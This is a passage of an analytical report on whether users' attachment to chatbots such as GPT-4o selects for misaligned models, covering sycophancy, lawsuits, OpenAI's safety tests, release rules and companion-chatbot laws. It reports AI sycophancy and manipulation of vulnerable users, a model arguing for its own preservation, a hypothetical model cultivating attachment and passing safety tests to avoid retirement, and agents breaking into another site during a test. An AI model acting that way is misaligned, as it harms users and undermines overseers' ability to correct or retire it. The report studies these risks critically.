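A small effect can become large over repeated rounds of selection. If the correlation between alignment and retention is −0.2, each round lowers alignment by about 0.23 standard deviations. Five rounds would lower it by about 1.2 standard deviations if successors inherited the whole change and each batch varied as much as the first. If luck causes as much variation in measured retention as true differences between models do, the drop per round shrinks to 0.16 standard deviations.

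Some of the side effect may also disappear before the next generation. Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, describes breeders who choose parents for one trait and find that they also score well on another. The offspring may score higher than average on the second trait, or lower, or no differently. The parents may owe their advantage on that trait to good pasture, which they can't pass on. Similarly, a fault that comes only from a chatbot's system prompt can easily be kept out of the next model.

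### Is the correlation positive or negative?

People may return to a model because it helps them. In that case, retention could be a better guide to helpfulness than a company's own tests. Walsh explains that when a trait is hard to measure, breeders can sometimes improve it faster by selecting on a different trait. Suppose retention has a correlation of 0.5 with how much a model really helps people, and the company's helpfulness test has a correlation of only 0.3. Choosing the best of five models by retention would then improve real helpfulness by 0.58 standard deviations, compared with 0.35 using the test.

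There is some evidence that people seek out useful advice. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants before each decision whether they wanted to discuss it with a chatbot. Participants asked for help more often with the kinds of decision where they later found the chatbot useful, and no more often with those where it pushed people furthest towards their initial leanings. The researchers also sent standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy in newer ones. If the market strongly rewarded flattery, we would expect newer models to be more sycophantic. But the researchers compared only the models' first replies, so they would have missed flattery that builds up over a long conversation.

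Flattery and dependence could make popularity and alignment negatively correlated. The best evidence is HH, the version of GPT-4o that did well in OpenAI's A/B tests and turned out to be extremely sycophantic. In Cheng's experiments, people also preferred a chatbot that made them less willing to apologise. These examples show that users can prefer a less aligned model, but not how often they do. Journalists have little reason to write about a popular update that made a model more honest, so the known cases probably make the correlation look more negative than it is.

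For some safeguards the correlation may be close to zero. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes "safety summaries", meant to help ChatGPT notice a risk of self-harm or violence that only becomes clear over time. In OpenAI's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without these summaries. A retention test probably wouldn't favour or penalise a safeguard that most people never notice.

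The worst case would be a model that deliberately made users attached to it so that they would stop its developer from retiring it. Its misalignment would then be the cause of the attachment, rather than a trait that happened to arise alongside it in training. Such a model might also behave well in safety tests, since failing them could get it retired.

There is no good public evidence that any model has deliberately made users fond of it to protect itself. Some critics said that GPT-4o had orchestrated the campaign to save it. A simpler explanation is that people who consulted the chatbot about everything also asked it how to save it, and it suggested slogans and drafted letters as it would for any other campaign. Claude Opus 4 did argue for its own preservation in Anthropic's tests, but that is different from spending months making users fond of it. Companion chatbots that make users feel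 guilty about leaving come closer, though they may simply be following their training or instructions.

Whether the pressure favours misaligned models probably depends on the subject. A wrong answer about a spreadsheet soon causes trouble, but someone may be pleased for years with a wrong answer about a family quarrel.

### How many users are strongly attached?

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which gives three main estimates of how many people show signs of serious trouble when they use ChatGPT.

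| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

With 800 million weekly users, 0.07 percent is 560,000 people and 0.15 percent is 1.2 million. The categories overlap, so we can't add them up.

OpenAI's category of heightened attachment is narrower than this report's definition of attachment. It covers signs that someone is attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. A woman who would grieve for GPT-4o but has a job and a happy family doesn't belong in it.

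The estimates could also be wrong in either direction, because rare cases are hard to count. Suppose 0.05 percent of users are over-attached, and a detector finds 80 percent of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It will flag about 0.14 percent of users, and roughly seven in ten of those will be false alarms. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more over-attached users. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and warns that its figures may change substantially.

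The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused the signs OpenAI counted. Some people have psychosis whether or not they use a chatbot, and they may talk to one about it. But mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk. They said that people prone to delusional thinking, who according to some studies could be 5 to 15 percent of the population, were among the most vulnerable to constant validation. That range is an estimate of how many people might be at risk, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs in a given week.

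### Was GPT-4o misaligned?

GPT-4o is the best-known example of a model that users tried to save, so the attachment argument would be much stronger if it was misaligned. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an online essay, lists it first among three OpenAI "warning shots". The essay blames GPT-4o's sycophancy on training on thumbs-up ratings and says that even after the April 2025 rollback, the model seemed to drive more delusions, suicides and unhealthy devotion than any other. *AI Craziness Additional Suicide Lawsuits and the Fate of GPT* reports that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would soon be gone.

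At least one version, HH, was misaligned by OpenAI's own standards. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes OpenAI's admission that the Model Spec, its published rulebook for its models, "explicitly discourages" sycophancy. HH therefore acted against OpenAI's stated intentions, even though OpenAI had rewarded that behaviour.

The later versions are harder to judge. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the replies that GPT-4o and the October 2025 update of GPT-5 gave in difficult conversations. It also ran an automated test on two versions of GPT-5.

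| Subject | Undesired replies from October's GPT-5, compared with GPT-4o (clinicians) | August's GPT-5: desired behaviour (automated test) | October's GPT-5: desired behaviour (automated test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe mental health symptoms | 39% fewer | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' judgments support the critics, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The automated test supports the critics less clearly, because the August version of GPT-5, GPT-4o's first replacement, also did badly on it. If failing in these conversations makes a model misaligned, then that version was misaligned too, yet hardly anyone campaigned to keep it. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, so none of these percentages describes ordinary use.

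GPT-4o's defenders reply that many people gained something real from it. They say it was more emotionally perceptive than its successor, and that users were right to be angry when OpenAI withdrew it because it had harmed a small minority. Little research exists on GPT-4o itself, but studies of earlier chatbots offer some support. Some users of the companion app Replika, when it ran on the much weaker GPT-3, told researchers without being asked that it had stopped them from taking their own lives. These reports can't show what would have happened without the app, but it would be unreasonable to ignore them.

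Both sides could be right about different users. Ten million people might feel a little less alone while a few hundred came to serious harm, and nobody has measured either number well. Popularity also explains part of GPT-4o's record. It was ChatGPT's default model for hundreds of millions of people, so we would expect it to feature in more tragedies than a model few people used.

### What the lawsuits allege

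The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of the worst cases have led to lawsuits. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents say ChatGPT validated his most destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames his misuse of the product, according to the Hindustan Times article *From murders to suicides*.

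Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that ChatGPT refused to advise Sam Nelson, a student, when he asked it about drugs while he was at school. His parents say this changed when GPT-4o arrived, and that he died at nineteen after following its advice. If their account is accurate, the newer model gave the same person a more obliging and more dangerous answer on the same subject.

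The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege in an October 2026 lawsuit that GPT-4o helped her stop taking her medication and urged her to hide this from her doctors. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they point out that the Model Spec doesn't let users override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, while its guidance on medical advice has less force.

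OpenAI contests these claims, and the courts have mostly dealt with procedure so far. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit to proceed in the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and then himself. The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that the suit duplicated another one but didn't decide whether the chatbot was to blame, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

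The lawsuits also suggest causes other than attachment. Complaints from November 2025 allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google announcement, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. If so, competition with Google helped a flawed model get released before any user had grown attached to it. Complaints also continued after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports a suit over a death in April 2026, two months after the model's removal.

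It is fair to call GPT-4o misaligned in a limited sense. HH broke its developer's rules, and other versions were too ready to validate people in distress, especially in long conversations, where OpenAI admits that its safeguards could "degrade". This was against those users' interests, even if most people who talked to GPT-4o were no worse off. So when OpenAI brought it back for paying users in August 2025, their attachment kept a less safe model in service. This was still far from the worst case, because there is no sign that the model had aims of its own.

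### GPT-5 and the return of friendliness

OpenAI has shown that a developer can act against the pressure. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and gave over 25 percent fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the charity Common Sense Media, agreed that GPT-5 was safer. They found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges.

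The pressure returned within about ten weeks of GPT-5's launch. Users who had liked GPT-4o found the new model cold, and by mid-October OpenAI was ready to accommodate them. Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Customers could now choose a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky", and OpenAI said that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations. Turley declared the Code Orange that month.

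But OpenAI made ChatGPT friendlier without simply restoring the old behaviour. In the same month, it reported that an update had cut poor replies about emotional reliance by about 80 percent, and the much later GPT-6 Astra combined warmth with relatively little sycophancy. The episode is therefore good evidence that commercial pressure for warmth persists, but weaker evidence of pressure for misalignment, because a developer that tests for these faults can meet some of the demand for warmth without them.

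### The other forces on a developer

Companies choose models on more than retention, and each additional criterion weakens the selection for retention. Suppose a company scores five candidates on capability, running cost and retention, and gives capability and cost each twice the weight of retention. If the three are uncorrelated, the top-scoring candidate will on average be 0.39 standard deviations above the mean on retention, compared with 1.16 if the company selected on retention alone. If retention has a correlation of −0.2 with alignment, and capability and cost are uncorrelated with alignment, the chosen model will on average be 0.08 standard deviations below the mean on alignment, instead of 0.23.

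In the same example, a company that also scores alignment directly can eliminate the harm from selecting for retention by giving alignment only one fifth as much weight as retention. But this protects users only from faults the company measures. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released HH, so it gave that fault close to zero weight. It has since added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

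Capability seems to be a stronger selection pressure than flattery in ordinary use, since Conlon and Schwardmann found that the choice of model mattered more to people than extra flattery. Capability can also favour a flattering model, as it did when OpenAI went back to GG.

The cost of running old models is a reason to retire them, and the most attached users probably can't pay enough to outweigh it. If all 1.2 million people with signs of heightened attachment paid $20 a month for ChatGPT, they would bring in $288 million a year. Many of them presumably use the free version, and most would probably stay if OpenAI replaced a model.

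People who are deeply attached to ChatGPT also can't do much for OpenAI's target of 5 percent more daily users, because most of them already visit every day. If half of the 800 million weekly users came on a given day, the target would require another 20 million daily visitors. A manager trying to reach it would do better to make the product slightly more pleasant for everyone, so the main commercial pressure is towards models that many people like a little.

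Most conversations aren't about companionship. Economists working with OpenAI found that about 2 percent of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans up to mid-2025 were about relationships or personal reflection, and less than half a percent were games or role play. A larger share of users ask other kinds of personal questions. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, about a third of the 900 million weekly users it had in February 2026. Someone who asks about a rash wants a correct answer but may not be able to tell it from a reassuring one.

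Legal costs could far exceed the revenue from attached users. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on its social networks. That is more than 60 times the $288 million in the example, although Meta is a different kind of company and OpenAI may never pay anything similar. Suits against OpenAI are accumulating. Survivors of a school shooting in Canada filed 30 in one day in September (Field, 2026, *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting*). In October, five private suits were filed in the same week as those from eight states (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states' action is still much smaller than the one 42 attorneys general brought against Meta in 2023.

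Some product changes are consistent with this pressure. In August 2026, two months after Florida sued, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI may have planned the product before the lawsuit.

Lawsuits are slow, however. OpenAI responded to both the Nelson and the Wan cases partly by pointing out that the model was no longer available. A judgment three years after a death can't remove a model the company has already retired, though it may make the company more careful with the next one.

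Bad publicity works faster. Several journalists who wanted to write about the flattery had already contacted the programmer Willison (2025) when OpenAI published its first account of the April 2025 update. But journalists rarely write about milder flattery, like GG's.

### Companions, assistants and business tools

The balance of these forces differs between markets. The judgements in the table are rough, because nobody has measured the pressure in any of the three.

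| Product | What the customer pays for | Pressure towards attachment | Effect on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Company | Strong | Probably harmful |
| General assistant | Help with many things, and sometimes company | Moderate | Mixed; most likely harmful in personal conversations |
| Business tool | Finished work | Weak | Small, though other pressures can be harmful |

Companion apps have little to sell except the relationship, and skill at other tasks won't make up for a companion that its user no longer likes. Considerations such as capability therefore dilute the pressure much less than they do at OpenAI. Chai and XiaoIce openly optimised their chatbots for engagement, and the farewell experiments show how easily that can turn into manipulation. The pressure isn't always bad for users, because a companion that makes people miserable may lose them, but it gives the company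 no reason to help users need the companion less.

Replika's early history shows that users can become attached to AI companions and that a model supplier might limit this. The app once ran on OpenAI's technology, and its former head of AI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they depended on their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Some OpenAI employees thought it was too risky to supply the app, while others thought adults should be free to use it. The two companies eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. A supplier can refuse to take part, but an app can look for another supplier or train its own model. OpenAI's plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT suggests that a supplier may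 also change its mind.

General assistants face moderate selection pressure. It is limited because they have to be good at many things, their developers run safety tests, and their wide use attracts scrutiny from journalists and attorneys general. But users choose these assistants for themselves and can switch easily, so developers care a great deal about whether users like them. The average effect on alignment may be close to zero, because people also leave models that give them bad answers. Even then, the pressure could still cause harm in the small share of conversations about people's marriages, fears or delusions.

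With business tools, the buyer is often not the user. A manager buying software for 500 employees will ask about price, security and accuracy, and is unlikely to renew a contract because one employee is fond of the chatbot. Employees' preferences still have some influence, and programmers in particular have favourite models, but a model's charm does little to make up for code that doesn't work.

Weak pressure towards attachment doesn't make business tools safe. *OpenAI's myopia* also lists an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Nobody had trained those agents to be lovable, and they weren't being kept in service because users were fond of them. The essay blames OpenAI for pursuing raw technical ability at the expense of the model's values, but that explanation is speculative, and the author later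 told readers to discount much of the essay.

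## What would stop attachment from deciding which models survive?

Attachment can affect what happens to a model when developers train it on users' reactions, when a company decides whether to release or retire it, and when developers pass its traits to later models. A remedy for one of these may do nothing about the others. For example, a company that ignores petitions to keep a model can still train its next model on thumbs-up ratings from the people who signed them.

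### Giving approval less weight in training

The simplest remedy is to give users' approval less weight. In the Great Wall example, with a penalty of 0.1, raters' slight preference for agreement increased the share of agreeable wrong answers from 20 to 65 percent. If the developer gave that preference half the weight, the share would rise only to 41 percent. With no weight, it would stay at 20 percent, and the developer would have to reward something else, such as accurate corrections, to lower it.

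Ignoring users' ratings altogether would also waste information, since OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Training a model on thumbs-down ratings alone would still be risky. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, users gave a thumbs-down when told that a booking had failed, which taught the chatbot to lie about it. It would be safer to have staff investigate thumbs-down ratings as complaints than to train the model on them.

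After the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". By August, it said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It gave no details of the new weights. In December, Altman reportedly asked for "better use of user signals", which suggests that the company soon wanted to rely more on users' reactions again. Long-term satisfaction is also a poor safeguard against attachment, because a woman who has replaced her friends with a chatbot may be satisfied with it for years.

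Anderson and colleagues would rather measure how people's lives go. They give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer the first time. If the chatbot repeats it for weeks, it can stop the user from facing the truth, but a rater who sees only one reply has no reason to mark it down. Anderson and colleagues suggest asking consenting users, days or weeks later, whether they regret a decision or have made progress towards a goal. Developers would at first use the answers only to evaluate models, and would train on them only once research had shown they were a valid measure.

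Such answers would arrive late and in small numbers, but training needs many rewards. A developer could train another model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation, and use its predictions as rewards. More simply, the developer could score single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider the other person's perspective. With either method, the chatbot might learn to score well without helping anybody.

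The follow-up answers could also mislead, because people who are fond of a chatbot are probably more likely to answer its maker's questions than people who gave up on it. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups can be biased and that collecting them could become intrusive. They reply that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking how. However, they propose an optional mode, so a company could adopt it and keep training its default chatbot on approval.

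### Tests that can stop a launch

Before April 2025, the safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The company used tests for deception and made-up answers more to track progress than to block launches. In its account of the failed update, OpenAI promised to stop a launch over these faults or personality problems, even when the A/B test looked good and the only evidence against the model was testers' judgement.

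OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. For some launches, it planned to have volunteers try the model first. This could reveal faults before the model reaches millions of people, though people who volunteer to try a new chatbot probably like chatbots more than most people do.

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard tests for future models. It now trains its models to encourage contact with other people. When a user says he prefers chatbots to people, the model might reply, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them." OpenAI says a language model checks whether the answers break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment.

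OpenAI was still running such tests in 2026. The system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a safety report published with the model, describes tests that use long conversations with simulated users. OpenAI introduced them partly because models were scoring near the maximum on older tests. The new model did worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, but the drop was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* added the first dedicated tests of how its models treat users under 18.

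In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi complains that OpenAI's measures for mental health and related subjects only check whether the model violated policy. A model could pass such a test and still be so endearing that people can't bear to lose it. There seems to be no public example of one of these tests stopping a version that had done well with users, so it is hard to judge how firm OpenAI's promise is.

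Outsiders can compare developers by running the same test on all their models, as Pulipaka and colleagues did with FIGS. But a good score doesn't show that a company would have held the model back if the score had been bad.

### A release rule that retention can't override

Suppose a company's current model gives in to pressure or flatters the user in 20 percent of 10,000 test conversations. The company decides in advance to release a new version only if it can be reasonably sure that this rate has risen by less than 2 percentage points. It then compares two candidates.

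| Version | Users returning the next day | Sycophancy failures | Largest plausible rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 50.0% | 20% | | |
| B | 50.5% | 23% | 4.1 points | Reject |
| C | 50.2% | 20% | 1.1 points | Release |

The "largest plausible rise" is the upper end of the 95 percent margin of error. For version B it is

3 + 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 10,000 + 0.23 × 0.77 / 10,000) × 100

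or about 4.1 points. B wins on retention but fails the rule, so the company releases C.

Under this rule, a candidate passes only if testing shows that it is safe enough. If a company instead blocked only versions with a statistically significant rise in sycophancy, it could get almost anything through by running a small test. With 200 conversations per model, even B's rise of 3 points would not be statistically significant. The stricter rule gives the company a reason to run a large test, because a small one would hold back good candidates as well as bad ones.

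The rule is also stricter than combining retention and honesty into a single score, which would let a large enough gain in retention make up for any amount of flattery. But if the company has 800 million weekly users, choosing C over B means about 2.4 million fewer people return each day. A manager who sees that figure first may never agree to the rule.

In the example, small increases could also add up. A version whose failure rate is 0.8 percentage points above the current model's would barely pass. Five such updates in a row would bring the rate to 24 percent, which is higher than the rate of the version the company rejected. The company can avoid this by comparing every candidate with a fixed limit instead of the previous model.

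Even a strict rule applies only to what the test covers. Williams and colleagues found that models that had learned to target a few vulnerable users looked normal on standard sycophancy tests, so the test conversations should include such users. Also, if a company trains its models on the test conversations, their scores will improve, but the models won't necessarily become more honest.

### Does the model try to keep the user?

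Sycophancy is only one way of bringing people back. The AI safety researcher who compared retention tests to reinforcement learning also proposed measuring whether a model tries to keep users by means other than helping them. Some of the behaviours would be easy to test:

- The user has a complete answer, but the model suggests another question anyway.
- The user needs a feature that costs money here and is free from a competitor, and the model recommends paying.
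- The user asks for an app that uses a language model, and the model picks its own maker's product when a better or cheaper one exists.
- The user wants to learn something, and the model teaches less in each session so that the user has to return more often.

The last two are speculative. The idea is that a model that learns one way of putting the company's interests ahead of the user's might learn others. The researcher thought existing tests, including the manipulative-design benchmark DarkBench, didn't measure this well.

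Any of these behaviours could be innocent, since a follow-up question is sometimes what a user needs. A company would learn more from the tests if it ran them on the versions it had rejected as well as those it had released. If the versions that won A/B tests also did more to hold on to users, the company would have evidence that its release process was selecting for such behaviour. It could also estimate how strongly retention correlates with one kind of misalignment.

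### Setting the retirement date at launch

A company could announce a model's retirement date at launch, before anyone has grown attached to it. If every model were retired after eighteen months, users' attachment couldn't keep one in service longer. Users would also know from the start how long the model would be available, whereas GPT-4o's users got fifteen days' notice of its final removal from ChatGPT.

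It isn't clear that this would reduce grief. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people knew that their daily conversations would end after four weeks, and their sadness at parting grew most in the last week. Knox and colleagues discuss the Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s that died if its owner neglected it. These deaths upset many children. Some well-kept Tamagotchis instead found a partner and left home, and Knox and colleagues suggest that a happy ending like this might reduce distress. An AI companion could become more independent over time, or reach the end of a story. Knox and colleagues also expect some users to object vehemently to a companion programmed to die.

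A fixed retirement date applies to good models as well as bad ones. If the successor turns out to be less honest, the company will have committed itself to removing the better model. It can break the commitment, but then users will learn that retirement dates are negotiable.

A more gradual transition would keep the old and new models available side by side. OpenAI effectively did this when it brought GPT-4o back for six months, and thousands of people still signed a petition at the end. An overlap gives people time to adjust, but it also keeps the old model in service, which the remedy is meant to prevent. Changing the old model little by little does not solve this because, as Knox and colleagues point out, a large enough update can itself feel like losing a companion.

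### Keeping the manner and replacing the model

Adjustable tone may do more to reduce the pressure. In April 2025 OpenAI promised to let people choose between several default personalities, because no single one could suit 500 million users. It later added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. If a new model can sound like the old one, people have less reason to defend the old one, and the company can withdraw faulty weights without taking away the tone people liked.

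A personality setting works only for people who are attached to a model's manner rather than to the model itself. The user who wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui" would probably not accept one as a substitute. A company also has to test each setting for honesty, since the people most at risk from flattery may choose the most agreeable one. A setting can also affect users who never chose it. OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality was optional, but the mentions of goblins it encouraged turned up in ChatGPT's other answers and in a later model.

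Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose a role as well as a tone. A "concierge" carries out requests, a "collaborator" thinks a problem through with the user, and a "coach" challenges the user when it matters. The coach would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it or switch roles. People could then ask for honesty in advance, much as they hire a trainer knowing they will want to stop early. But someone already attached to an agreeable model may never choose the coach.

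Storing a retired model's weights, as Anthropic has promised to do, makes retirement reversible and costs far less than running the model. But it does little for users who still want to talk to the model, and knowing that it still exists may encourage campaigns to bring it back. Knox and colleagues suggest going further, with insurance that would pay to keep a companion running or contracts that would require a company to publish its code. Published weights would let devoted users keep a model without the company having to offer it to everyone, but the company couldn't withdraw it if it turned out to harm people.

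### Keeping old favourites out of new models

None of these retirement policies prevents a model's traits from reaching its successors. To prevent that, a developer retiring a model could stop using ratings of the model's answers and check any answers it reuses as training examples. It could also filter out text in which users promote a persona from its training data. OpenAI did some of this to get rid of the goblins.

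Filtering is unlikely to catch a habit as subtle as agreeing too readily, and discarding old ratings would lose useful information about bad answers. It would be better to test each new model for the faults of the last one, which would catch them whether the model had inherited them or learned them afresh. Anderson and colleagues recommend rerunning the same tests after every major update to see whether the model has started to agree with people more.

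### What a company owes to attached users

Some people will object that this treats attached users as a source of error, when they have the most to lose. Knox and colleagues think that suddenly losing a companion could cause grief, depression and anxiety, and might contribute to a suicide if someone relied on it for support. These causal links are hypotheses, but people have mourned lost products. In Japan, owners of Sony's AIBO robot dogs held mourning ceremonies after repair services ended.

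Adults are also entitled to make choices that a company thinks unwise. According to The Decoder, when OpenAI began routing ChatGPT users' emotional messages to a stricter model in 2025, it didn't notify them, and they could find out only by asking. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o was then getting advice from a different model without knowing it. Even if the switch made the advice safer, OpenAI could have told users.

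The argument from choice is weaker when users can't tell what they are choosing. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the flattering chatbot as objective, and people can't give informed consent to flattery they mistake for analysis. Users' choices also affect other people if their ratings help train the next model.

The objection is therefore more convincing about how a company retires a model than about whether it may retire one. Users can reasonably expect notice, an honest explanation and help moving to something else. It is much harder to argue that a company must keep running a model it believes is harmful just because the people it may be harming want to keep it. A company that retires a harmless model to save a little money has a weaker case.

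### What the law requires

Companies have little reason to adopt remedies that lose them users, so legislators have begun to intervene. New York and California have passed laws on AI companions, and China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026.

New York's law covers products that act as a friend, partner, coach, mentor or source of emotional support, according to Mondaq's *State "Companion Bot" Laws*. California's first companion law, SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. In September 2026 the state passed a second law, Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, which will replace SB 243's rules for minors. The table lists the provisions in the American laws most directly related to engagement or dependence.

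| Law | In force from | Limits on engagement or dependence | General assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 5, 2025 | Reminder at least every three hours that the companion is an AI | Only those that act as companions |
| California's SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | Probably some |
| California's Adam's Law | Mostly July 1, 2027 | For children, one hour at a time and two hours a day; no push notifications; limits on memory | Probably some |

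The reminder required by New York law is unlikely to weaken an attachment, because people who mourned GPT-4o already knew that it was software. The law also requires companies to respond properly when users mention suicide or self-harm, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California came close to regulating the selection pressure itself. A July 2025 committee analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 243 as requiring reasonable steps against "engagement-maximizing strategies" that manipulate users. The law as passed has no such general duty. It requires companies to tell people who might be misled that they are talking to an AI, to have a protocol for suicide and self-harm, and to give minors some extra protection. Companies must also report to the state from 2027. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) describes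 these reports as covering crisis referrals and safety protocols, so they will reveal little about dependence. There seems to have been no public enforcement case under SB 243 so far.

Adam's Law is much stronger. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that only a parent with a linked account can change a child's default settings. Companies that admit children must also assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and describe how they will reduce them. The law therefore requires a check at the stage where OpenAI's own process failed in April 2025. The assessment covers severe psychological harm to children, so it may miss a model that makes millions of adults slightly too dependent.

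A company can avoid most of these duties by keeping children out. But every company the law covers must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Both California laws use the same definition of a companion chatbot. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, think this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a system can do rather than on how the company markets it. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance.

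Companies have noticed that such definitions matter. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that they are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. If the rules exempted general assistants, they would not cover ChatGPT, the product involved in the best-known case of attachment.

General consumer protection law may be harder to avoid because it applies whether or not a chatbot counts as a companion. Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny* describes a letter in which 42 attorneys general warned that "sycophantic and delusional" answers may break consumer protection and children's privacy laws. But a court would still have to decide that flattering a customer can be illegal.
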